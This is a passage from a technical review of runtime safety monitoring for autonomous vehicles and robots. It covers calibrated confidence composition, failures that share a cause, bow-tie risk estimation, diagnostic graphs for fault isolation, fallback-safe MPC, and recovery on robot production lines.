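
- initial state: the vehicle starts somewhere from which it can avoid a violation
- dynamics: the vehicle moves approximately as the equations predict
- observation: the sensor readings differ from the true state only within known limits

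To find suitable assumptions, the researchers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to verify each box separately. The boxes that pass form the assumption. The researchers then split this assumption into parts that separate monitors can check, and combine the parts using "and", "or" and "not" into a formula that implies safety.

**2. Build a calibrated monitor for each assumption.** Each monitor outputs a confidence m, the estimated probability that its assumption holds given the observations so far. Raw confidences are often wrong, so the researchers correct them with Platt scaling:

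m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(aL + b)), with L = ln(m / (1 − m))

The parameters a and b are fitted to held-out data that record whether the assumption held. A weight λ sets how heavily the fit penalises overconfidence relative to underconfidence. At λ = 0.5 the penalties are equal, and at λ = 0.8 the penalty for overconfidence is four times as large. Each monitor can have its own data, so separate teams can develop the monitors.

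**3. Combine the confidences according to the formula.** Suppose the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway if it starts in a verified state, moves as expected, and has an accurate position from either its camera or a satellite receiver. With confidences of 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 and 0.8, and assuming independence, the combined confidence is

0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.91

An "or" can always be rewritten using "and", because the probability of A or B is the probability of A plus that of B minus that of both. The remaining problem is therefore how to estimate the probability that several assumptions all hold. Ruchkin and colleagues propose five rules, given here for two monitors:

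- The product, m₁m₂, is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated.
- The weighted average, w₁m₁ + w₂m₂, gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less.
- The power product, (m₁m₂)², is a deliberately cautious version of the product. With n monitors, each confidence is raised to the power n.
- Logistic regression, 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁m₁ − w₂m₂)), learns its weights from examples.
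- Sequential Bayes starts from a neutral value and multiplies it at each time step by p(m₁, m₂ | both hold) / p(m₁, m₂), which shows how much more common the present pair of confidences is when both assumptions hold.

For confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72, the equally weighted average is 0.85 and the power product is 0.52. Of the five rules on the list, only the last two require joint data, meaning simultaneous recordings of both monitors with a note of whether the assumptions held.

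#### The error bounds

The calibration error measures how far the confidence differs from how often the system is actually safe. If the system turns out to be safe in 65% of the moments when the confidence is 0.8, the error at that level is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average over all moments, and the maximum calibration error is the largest error at any level.

Let c₁ and c₂ be the maximum calibration errors of the two monitors. The expected calibration error of the product is then at most the larger of 4c₁c₂ and

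√(Var m₁ × Var m₂) + c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂

If both monitors have a maximum error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the bound is 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.19. The proof covers only two assumptions and requires three conditions: the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, each monitor already contains all the information the combined confidence gives about its assumption, and knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's output more variable.

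The bound is loose in practice. In one of the two case studies, the mountain car, the monitors had maximum errors of about 0.16 and 0.32, which puts the bound above 0.5, but the measured error of the product was 0.087. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, because an average can stay high when one assumption has almost certainly failed. For example, confidences of 1 and 0 average 0.5, although the chance that both assumptions hold is 0.

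A combined confidence that is accurate about the assumptions may still be inaccurate about safety. The end-to-end bound covers this gap: the expected calibration error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where

- e₁ limits the chance that a real run is safe when the model cannot reproduce it
- e₂ limits the chance that a run the model can reproduce is safe when it breaks the assumptions
- e₃ is the expected calibration error of the combined confidence for the assumptions themselves

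If the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, so the only possible mismatch is a system that stays safe after an assumption fails. Such a safe run counts as an error because the monitor's confidence is too low. The cart-pole of Lin and colleagues stayed upright under many unfamiliar conditions, so e₂ could be large for that kind of system.

For the same reason, the bound on overconfidence is simpler. If the combined confidence never exceeds the true probability that the assumptions hold by more than some amount, it never exceeds the true probability of safety by more than that amount. This bound doesn't include e₁ or e₂, so engineers who care mainly about missed alarms don't need to know how often the system stays safe when an assumption fails.

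### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural-network controllers. For each vehicle, the safety proof needed two assumptions to be true at the same time.

The mountain car counts as safe if it reaches the top of its hill within 110 steps. The errors in its position and speed readings depend on its motion and location. The state monitor simulates many combinations of starting position and sensor error, weights them by how well they fit the observations, and reports the share of the weight that lies in the verified region. The motion monitor uses ModelGuard to test whether the last six observations are consistent with the equations of motion. The hill was sometimes steeper than these equations allowed. The 2,002 runs contained 196,449 moments to score.

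The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. Its state monitor estimates whether its distance and heading lie in the verified region, and its motion monitor checks the last four observations. The test used 3,880 moments from 194 runs. The vehicle initially headed towards the pipeline and had to turn sharply. In about a third of runs, a jammed fin limited the turn.

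The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of safe outcomes, taken from whichever of ten bands has the largest difference. A negative value means the confidence was too low in every band.

| Confidence | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration error | Car: overconfidence | Underwater: AUROC | Underwater: calibration error | Underwater: overconfidence |
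|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Motion monitor | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Power product | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.821 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
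| Sequential Bayes | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

Every combination separated safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone. The improvement was clear for the car, but for the underwater vehicle the product was only slightly better than the state monitor (AUROC 0.821 against 0.796), with almost the same calibration error. The product and the power product have the same AUROC because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 does not change their ranking.

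Sequential Bayes reached 0.917 on the underwater vehicle, but the comparison is uneven because it had joint data and accumulated evidence over time, while the other rules used only the present confidences. On the car, it was calibrated worse than every other rule and every single monitor, probably because successive readings share most of their observations and the rule counts each reading as fresh evidence. Logistic regression, which also used joint data, was the best calibrated on the underwater vehicle and tied with the product for best on the car.

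We can also use the measurements to check the end-to-end bound. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time. If we use these shares for e₁ + e₂ and the product's measured calibration errors, 0.087 and 0.109, for e₃, the bound limits the error to 0.27 for the car and 0.17 for the underwater vehicle. The actual errors for safety were 0.129 and 0.107, both below these limits.

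The effect of tuning for caution depended on the rule and the vehicle. With λ raised to 0.8, the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle fell from 0.184 to −0.08, but its calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, overconfidence fell from 0.467 to 0.228 with the weighted average and from −0.018 to −0.237 with logistic regression, but only from 0.180 to 0.176 with the product. The car's motion monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning, not as the final judgement of safety.

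### When failures share a cause

The product rule depends on independence, and the effect of a wrong independence assumption differs between "and" and "or". Take two assumptions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, both perfectly calibrated:

| Safety requires | Confidence if independent | Possible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Either assumption | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 | 0.9 to 1 |

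Suppose two components work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and a monitor combines these scores as if failures were independent. If safety requires both components to work, the estimated probability of safety is at most 0.02 too high. If either is enough, the estimated chance of failure is 2%, but the true chance could be 10%, five times as high. This ratio grows as the components become more reliable. Two sensors that each fail once in a thousand trips would fail together once in a million trips if their failures were independent, but once in a thousand if they always failed together.

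Fog shows how this happens. Suppose, for illustration, that there is fog 10% of the time, and that a camera and a lidar fail at these rates:

| | Camera fails | Lidar fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 82% | 92% | 75% |
| Clear air | 2% | 12% | 0.24% |
| Overall | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |

The overall confidences are again 0.9 and 0.8. Within each kind of weather the failures are independent, but over all weather the sensors fail together 7.8% of the time, instead of the 2% expected if failures were independent overall. At least one sensor therefore works about 92% of the time, not 98%. Assuming independence makes the redundancy look safer than it is, because the backup tends to fail when the other sensor does.

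The same fog has the opposite effect when the car needs both sensors. Both work 78% of the time, more than the 72% found by multiplying their individual rates, because the failures overlap and so spoil fewer trips. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming independence "is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". That warning is correct for redundant sensors, where either one is enough. But their two case studies use the formula for when both are needed, and there a shared cause makes the product too cautious. The product is overconfident there only if the failures occur together less often than chance would predict. For example, suppose glare disables a camera 10% of the time and darkness disables it 20% of the time. Glare and darkness never coincide, so the camera works 70% of the time, not 72%.

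In real systems, errors in different components often share a cause. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes in a safety calculation that dangerous errors of different sensors are approximately independent, but acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that independence is reasonable for some conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar, but warns about two less visible shared causes. Frozen or delayed frames can corrupt the data before the software combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' measurements relative to one another while each sensor still appears healthy.

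Trained models can share errors even when their inputs differ. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that engineers cannot assume errors are independent even with different data sources. The digits are very different from road scenes, so the result suggests that perception systems in cars could share errors but does not estimate how often they do. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a larger example from outside robotics, the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar.

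Monitors can also miss the same failures. In the OpenVLA runs of Liu and colleagues, the image check missed 30 of 75 failures and the forecast missed 17. If the misses were independent, about 7 failures would have been missed by both, but the actual number was 13. With π0, the expected number was about 4 and the actual number 9. One probable reason is that the forecast uses the image check's own features and scoring network, so both will miss a failure that those features do not reflect. Some failures may also be hard for any monitor to detect. The false alarms overlapped as well, so their total was slightly lower than it would have been if they were independent.

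A monitor can also depend on the component it checks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires the two to be sufficiently independent, and that engineers must analyse both common causes of failure and failures that spread from one to the other. Runtime assurance designs therefore usually prevent the safety monitor from using a learned component's outputs. Because monitors restricted to simpler methods often perform poorly, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a monitor can use those outputs without losing the safety guarantee.

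Engineers can reduce the problem by making the shared cause an input to the calculation. In the fog example, a car that can detect fog can use confidences of 0.18 and 0.08 in fog and 0.98 and 0.88 in clear air. Assuming independence then gives the correct results of 25% in fog and 99.8% in clear air. This works only for causes that engineers have thought of and that the car can measure.

### Estimating risk with bow-tie diagrams

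*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) includes such causes in a running estimate of the accident rate. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how an everyday event can become an accident. Threats are on the left, the loss of control (the "top event") is in the middle, and consequences are on the right. Barriers on the lines between them can stop one from leading to the next.

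Their diagram for a simulated car has two threats, a pedestrian crossing and another vehicle in the way. The trained driving network is the barrier against both. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. A radar-based emergency brake is then the last barrier before a collision. With s for the present conditions, the rates are

- R(top) = R(pedestrian) × P(network fails | s) + R(vehicle) × P(network fails | s)
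- R(collision) = R(top) × P(brake fails | s)

The conditions s include the weather, known faults and the outputs of the runtime monitors. The car's monitors are an autoencoder that detects unfamiliar scenes and blur and occlusion detectors for three cameras. The chance of a collision within time t is 1 − exp(−R(collision) × t).

Suppose the car meets two threats a minute, the network fails to handle 10% of them, and the brake fails in 20% of emergencies. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 a minute, or a 3.9% chance in the next minute. If a camera becomes blurred and the network's failure rate rises to 50%, the chance becomes 18%. On an empty road with no threats, the same blur would not raise the chance of a collision, so a monitor's output matters only as much as it changes the chance of an accident.

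Hartsell and colleagues estimate the failure rates from simulations in which only one threat can occur. If k of n scenes with a given condition end in the top event, they set the barrier's chance of success to 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 11 such events in 30 scenes with a blurred camera, this gives 1 − 12/32 = 0.625. They used 300 scenes to estimate how well the network handles vehicles.

Testing every combination of conditions would take far more data, so they estimate the effect of each condition separately. For two conditions, the simplified formula they used is

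P(success | s₁, s₂) = P(success | s₁) × P(success | s₂) / P(success)

One way to estimate the probability that a barrier works when two conditions hold together is to multiply its success probabilities under each condition and divide by its overall success probability. This requires strong independence assumptions and can give impossible answers when they fail. For example, if the barrier works 60% of the time overall, 90% of the time under one condition and 80% under the other, the estimated probability is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.2.

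The calculation also assumes that, once the conditions are known, no two barriers share a failure mode. Rain that weakens both the camera network and the radar doesn't violate this assumption, because rain is one of the conditions. A power fault that disabled both would violate it, unless the fault were also included as a condition. The published follow-up, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), stores the estimated probabilities in lookup tables that the car consults while driving.

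Hartsell and colleagues tested their method of estimating collision rates in 608 simulated scenes with varying weather and camera faults. Scenes with higher estimated rates had more collisions on average. The changing estimate also fit the observed collisions better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the true average for those scenes, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. This is strong evidence that the conditions matter, but the outcome of a typical scene was only about 5% more probable under the changing estimate than under the fixed rate. The method overestimated the risk when its estimate was above one collision a minute.

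These simulated cars crashed far more often than would be acceptable on the road. Hartsell and colleagues note that accidents in a finished product usually come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom finds. The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each step from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in 0.217 seconds.

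Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle. The estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25 when one thruster lost power, then fell to 0.15 after the control software redistributed the work among the other thrusters. They had not yet checked these estimates against collisions in a large set of runs.

A bow-tie diagram requires a list of hazards, and the estimated risk leaves out any hazard not on the list. Confidence composition instead requires a model simple enough to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues liken ReSonAte to their sequential Bayes rule because both need either joint data or strong independence assumptions.

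### Confidence that depends on the amount of evidence

All these calculations treat the probabilities as known, although some rest on thousands of examples and others on a handful. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep track of the difference. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and record how often a component succeeds and fails in each. From r successes and f failures they calculate

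- belief: r / (r + f + 2)
- disbelief: f / (r + f + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + f + 2)

A pedestrian detector with 18 successes and no failures in night rain gets a belief of 0.90, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.10. One with 180 successes and 20 failures gets 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The beliefs are nearly equal, but the first detector needs more testing, while the second has a known weakness.

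If the vehicle estimates a 70% chance that it is raining, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather. The program can also average a component's scores across situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. This average can hide a serious weakness. A detector that works 99% of the time in dry weather and 80% of the time in rain has an overall rate of 97% if it rains 10% of the time.

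Herd and colleagues apply this to one component at a time, with a detector trained on ordinary driving images as their main example. They consider a single statistical model of the whole vehicle too hard to build and too prone to error. In principle, the result for perception could serve as evidence for an assumption the planner relies on, but they leave combining components in this way to future work.

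## Finding the faulty component and choosing a response

A vehicle that has lost its camera needs a different response from one on ice, so after an alarm it helps to know what went wrong. Fault isolation means inferring the source of a fault from the pattern of scores. Suppose the taxiing aircraft has a learned controller and three scores:

- the camera–odometry gap: the difference between the two estimates of the aircraft's offset
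- the dynamics residual, with the camera network measuring the new state
- the command gap: the difference between the learned controller's command and the one the simple steering rule gives for the same estimate

| Fault | Camera–odometry gap | Dynamics residual | Command gap | Same pattern as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera estimates jump about | High | High | Normal | Slippery surface |
| Slippery surface | High | High | Normal | Jumping camera estimates |
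| Camera always 2 metres off | High | Normal | Normal | Odometry drift |
| Odometry drift | High | Normal | Normal | Constant camera error |
| Controller error | Normal | Normal | High | None |

When the aircraft slides sideways on a slippery surface, the wheels do not register the movement, so the odometry disagrees with the camera even though the camera is right. A third source, such as a satellite receiver, would show which one is wrong. Comparing estimates over time can also help, because a slide continues in one direction while erratic estimates jump in both.

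The controller error has its own pattern only because the controller takes the state estimate as its input. If a single network turned images directly into commands, a monitor could not separate camera errors from controller errors this way.

### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, automate this reasoning for the perception part of the loop. Their method has four steps:

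1. Engineers list the ways in which each module and its output can fail.
2. They write diagnostic tests, each covering a few of these failures. A typical test compares the obstacles found by the lidar with those found by the camera, and either passes or fails.
3. They connect tests and failures in a graph and add known relations, for example that a module has failed if its output is wrong.
4. While the car drives, a program looks for the set of failures that best explains the test results.

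The simplest version of the program chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the disagreements. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other, a single camera fault explains both disagreements. This method fails when sensors share an error. If the camera and lidar both miss a deer that the radar detects, the program wrongly identifies the radar as faulty.

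Another version chooses the most probable set, using the reliability of each test and the frequency of each failure. Let fᵢ be 1 if failure i is present and 0 if not. The chance that a test passes is then

P(pass) = Π (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

where dᵢ is the chance that the test detects failure i and aᵢ is the chance of a false alarm. With values of 0.9 and 0.05 for both sensors, the camera–lidar test passes 90% of the time when both work and 9.5% of the time when only the camera has failed. When both have failed, the formula gives 1%. But if both have missed the same deer, their outputs agree and the test will pass, so this version also handles shared errors badly.

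Antonante and colleagues also calculate how many simultaneous failures the smallest-set method is certain to identify. For the driving software they tested, the number is five if every test fails whenever something it covers has failed. It is three if a test may pass only when everything it covers has failed, and zero if a test may pass when anything it covers has failed. In their experiments, they assumed tests of the last kind, which are the easiest to build.

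The software was Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, running in a simulator. Three of its modules detect obstacles, using lidar, camera and radar respectively, and a fourth fuses their results. Eighteen tests compared the four modules' outputs in pairs, checking for missing or invented obstacles, positions more than 2.5 metres apart, and different labels. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle.

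| Method | Individual failures judged correctly | Presence of any fault judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable set | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Graph neural network (best of four at identification) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Always blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything a failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The most probable set was less than one percentage point better than a fixed ranking of the modules that trusted the radar most and the camera least. These percentages also count failures that the program correctly judged absent. The most-probable-set method found about 67% of the failures that were present.

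The probabilistic graph did worse at detecting faults because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend using a simple rule to detect faults and the graph to identify the faulty component. An engineer could let any failed test raise the alarm, then use the graph to look for the source.

### The earliest corrupted stage

Faults spread around the loop, so several components may have produced wrong outputs by the time of an accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, traces each failure to the first thing that went wrong. It divides the loop into six stages: observations, state and memory, predicted dynamics, planning, control, and feedback. An analyst records the "first corrupted object", what it affected later, and whether feedback made the error persist.

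In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is partly out of view. The robot's memory loses the obstacle's position, so the dynamics model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in carrying out the command then leaves too little time to stop. The prediction was wrong, but the rule assigns the failure to state and memory.

The collision alone would not show which component was at fault. Wang and colleagues warn against automatically attributing a collision to the predictive model, because the model may have been adequate while the safety cost or the conversion of plans into commands was wrong. They also found few studies that trace the whole chain from prediction to consequence.

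In a simulator, an analyst can replay the run and correct one stage at a time. If the robot avoids the obstacle once it has the true state, the state estimate was at fault. A robot in operation doesn't know the true state, so this method is more useful for investigating accidents than for choosing a response.

Applied literally, the rule would nearly always identify perception as the faulty component, since every estimate is slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues separately define a decision-critical error as one that changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. Restricting the rule to such errors would exclude a 5-centimetre camera error that doesn't change the plan.

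### Matching the response to the fault

If camera-based perception has failed, the fallback must use other sensors. If the dynamics model is wrong, the camera can still guide the vehicle, but replanning with the same model would repeat the bad predictions. Slowing down and keeping wider margins would help more. If only the controller is wrong, a trusted controller can take over, as in the Simplex architecture, and still rely on the perception system and dynamics model.

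When two faults produce the same pattern, the vehicle can choose a response that is safe for both, so engineers need to separate faults only where the best responses differ. If the aircraft can't tell whether its camera estimates are jumping or the runway is slippery, it can brake gently with its wheel straight, which needs no camera and little grip. It must allow enough room, though. If the surface halves the aircraft's deceleration from 1 to 0.5 m/s², stopping from 5 m/s takes 25 metres instead of 12.5.

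### Planning so that an escape remains available

Braking without a camera is safe only if the aircraft has enough room when it starts braking. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans normal flight so that the aircraft keeps that room. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

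The method distinguishes the state estimate x̂, which comes from trained perception and may become arbitrarily wrong, from a fallback measurement y. The measurement y comes from simpler sensors, such as wheel encoders. It stays accurate but does not reveal the whole state. The method also needs a recovery set, a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain using y alone. For the aircraft this means being stopped on the runway, and for a drone it could mean having landed in a field. At every time step:

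1. The controller plans a normal route and an escape route. The escape route may use only y after the first command.
2. It calculates every state the vehicle could reach on the escape route, given fixed limits on the error in x̂ and on disturbances such as wind. All of these states must be safe, and the route must end in the recovery set.
3. The two routes must start with the same command, which the vehicle carries out.
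4. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the vehicle follows the rest of the escape route it has already calculated, so it never uses the suspect new estimate.

In the taxiing test, the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the limits on perception error were 1.3 metres for offset and 7 degrees for heading. Suppose the aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop with its wheel straight. An unnoticed heading error of 7 degrees would carry it 12.5 × sin 7° = 1.5 metres sideways while stopping. An aircraft that appears to be parallel to the centreline must therefore keep its estimated offset below 6 − 1.3 − 1.5 = 3.2 metres.

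The safety proof rests on four assumptions:

- The motion model and the limits on disturbances are correct.
- The fallback measurement stays accurate.
- A recovery set exists, and the vehicle has an escape route at the start.
- The perception error stays within its limit until the alarm sounds.

The last assumption requires the alarm to come no later than the first excessive error, so careful planning cannot make up for a late alarm. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate the detector on runs with faults instead of normal runs. From each run, they take the anomaly score at the moment the error first exceeds its limit. They then set the threshold low enough that only a small share δ of these scores would fail to trigger the alarm.

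With n such runs, the chance of missing a fault in a new run is at most δ + 1/(n + 1) if conditions have not changed since calibration. A limit of 5% requires at least 20 runs with faults. The bound holds even for a useless detector, but its threshold would be so low that the vehicle would stop almost immediately on every trip, so poor detection reduces availability rather than safety.

The simulated aircraft's perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added darkness, rain and snow. After 100 calibration runs, the share of missed faults in 900 test runs stayed below the bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would otherwise have run off.

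A drone simulation showed why a controller has to plan an escape before a fault occurs. With a perfect monitor, the drone slowed down at a road and crossed only when it had a safe way to land on the far side. With a different controller that searched for an escape only after the drone lost its vision, the drone came down on the road.

### Correcting the estimate instead

Stopping the car ends the trip, but *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that keeps it driving on a pessimistic estimate of its state. A Bayesian neural network is trained on 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true states to predict which true states could have produced a given output. The network's weights are random, so repeated runs give a range of answers. At runtime, the program samples possible states, discards any from which no command could keep the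 car safe, and passes the riskiest of the rest to the controller. If the camera's estimate is that the car ahead is 20 metres away, but the plausible distances range from 14 to 24 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 14 metres away.

The safety proof requires the true state to be in the set. It also requires any command that is safe in a riskier state to be safe in a less risky one. The second requirement is reasonable for following distance but questionable for steering. If the car may be very close to the left edge of its lane or fairly close to the right edge, steering right protects it in the riskier first case but endangers it in the second.

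Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated driving scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with trained perception. Correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

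Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the predicted set. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The controller also seems to matter, because correction rescued 6 of 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third.

Correction and switching to a fallback suit different faults, though Miao and colleagues did not compare them. Correction works only while the perception output contains information about the state and the errors resemble those in the training pairs, as in familiar kinds of fog. A fallback that does not use the camera can handle perception errors of any size, but it starts only after an alarm and works only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. A car could use correction while the set of plausible states is small and switch to a fallback when the set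 grows too large or the image becomes unfamiliar.

### Robots that acted on their alarms

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connects a monitor to a robot's recovery routines. The monitor is a vision-language model that receives the task instruction and the last eight sets of camera images. It estimates whether the robot has failed or finished, and which phase of the task the robot is in. The phase matters because a robot that drops an object while picking it up may need a different recovery from one that drops it during a handover.

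In 40 real trials, a two-armed robot packed reels into a box. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. In 40 simulated sorting trials, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot recovered from all 11. The robot made no unnecessary recoveries in either set, although with 40 trials per set the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Ajith and colleagues report no trials without the monitor, so it is uncertain how many tasks it saved.

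Recognising failures took more labelled data than recognising phases. On a separate set of recordings, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93% of the time after training on 52 labelled runs. Its average precision for failures was only 0.46, and rose to 0.72 with 100 runs.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on a Korean production line that inserts three cables into a motor and solders them. The robot avoids much of the isolation problem by having a separate detector for each anomaly. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, with two failures in 324 operations. In both failures, a cable vibrated as it snapped into its hole and briefly looked fully inserted, so the robot moved on too early.

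After this run, Kim and colleagues added a framework for eight anomalies:

| Anomaly | Detector | Remedy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong motor size | Size of the motor in the image | Stop, worker removes motor | 100% |
| Foreign object or badly placed motor | Vision-language model | Stop, worker corrects it | 98.3% |
| Missing or wrong cable | Feature distance from normal images | Stop, worker replaces cable | 96.7% |
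| Lamp failure or blocked camera | Image brightness | Stop, worker checks both | 100% |
| Insertion ends too early | Success signal must last 0.5 seconds | Robot continues inserting | 100% |
| Insertion fails | Time limit | Robot discards cable and tries another | 100% |
| Soldering fails | Check for a loose cable | Stop, worker inspects | 78% |
| Solder feeder fails | Feeder's own error signal | Stop, worker repairs feeder | 100% |

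The detection rates come from later tests in which the researchers deliberately caused the anomalies. Only one of these remedies, the retry after an insertion timeout, was in use during the production run. The weakest detector reuses the insertion check. After soldering, the robot releases the cable, and if the cable falls back into the hole, the joint has failed. Workers still inspect finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, partly because this detector is weak.

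This approach works well on a production line, where the robot does one known step at a time and can usually stop safely while a worker helps. A car in traffic can encounter many more kinds of fault and may have no safe place to stop.

### Deadlines

An alarm has to come early enough to leave time for isolating the fault, choosing a response and carrying it out. In an extra scenario for the Apollo tests, a deer crossed the road. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at 8.43 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would have needed 1.4 seconds and 5.9 metres to stop. At constant speed it would have covered that distance in 0.7 seconds, so even an alarm one second before the collision would have left just enough room. The stopping figures are calculated, because the car did not brake in the test.

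RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for packing reels. The car approaching the deer would travel 1.7 metres in that time. If isolating the fault takes longer than detecting it, the vehicle can start with a response that is safe for every likely cause, such as easing off the accelerator, and choose a more specific one later.

### Repeated switching

The deer alarm also stopped for a while before the collision. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar did not detect it, so the tests passed. A car that resumed normal driving whenever its alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer.

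A common way to stop an alarm from switching rapidly on and off when the score hovers around one value is hysteresis, which uses a higher threshold to raise the alarm than to clear it. A monitor might raise the alarm at a score of 5 and clear it only after the score has stayed below 3 for two seconds. This may not be enough if the response itself lowers the score. A car that slows down on ice slides less, so its dynamics residual falls and the alarm clears. The car then speeds up and slides again. To break this cycle, the monitor needs more evidence that the road has changed than a low score at low speed.

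Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by never returning to normal operation after an alarm, which they describe as a limitation. Ajith and colleagues reduced unstable outputs through training. They penalised a model for sudden changes of phase and for producing different outputs for the same moment in overlapping windows of images. They trained it on every labelled moment in a window instead of only the last. In a test with a simpler version of their monitor, the share of false phase changes fell from 15.2% to 5.0%.

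### When the fallback causes harm

A fallback has drawbacks and dangers of its own. The soldering robot, which works without a fence, slows to 70% of normal speed when someone comes near and stops when someone reaches into its workspace. In a replay of data from ten motors, these responses added about 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table.

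Even at 70% speed, the faster arm carries up to 0.295 joules of energy, which is below the limit of 0.49 joules for contact with a hand but above the limit of 0.11 joules for a face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms stay below head height. Meeting the face limit would require slowing to about 43% speed.

Frequent false alarms can make a drastic fallback worse than no response for a road vehicle. Suppose a dangerous fault is present in one check in 10,000, and a monitor detects 90% of faults but raises false alarms in 1% of normal checks. Only about 0.9% of its alarms are real. If an unhandled fault causes a crash 10% of the time, ignoring an alarm leads to a crash about 0.09% of the time. If a sudden stop in heavy traffic causes a crash 0.2% of the time, stopping at every alarm causes more than twice as many crashes as ignoring them all. Slowing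 gently could still reduce crashes overall if it prevented most of the crashes from real faults and rarely caused one.

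## Monitors that predict failure of the whole loop

An end-to-end monitor predicts whether the whole system will violate a safety requirement. If F is the set of failure states and the vehicle keeps using its normal controller, the monitor's target is

- y = 1 if the true state enters F within the next T seconds
- y = 0 otherwise

For the taxiing aircraft, F contains every position at least 10 metres from the centreline. A perception error matters only if it takes the aircraft into F, and the monitor does not have to identify the faulty component.

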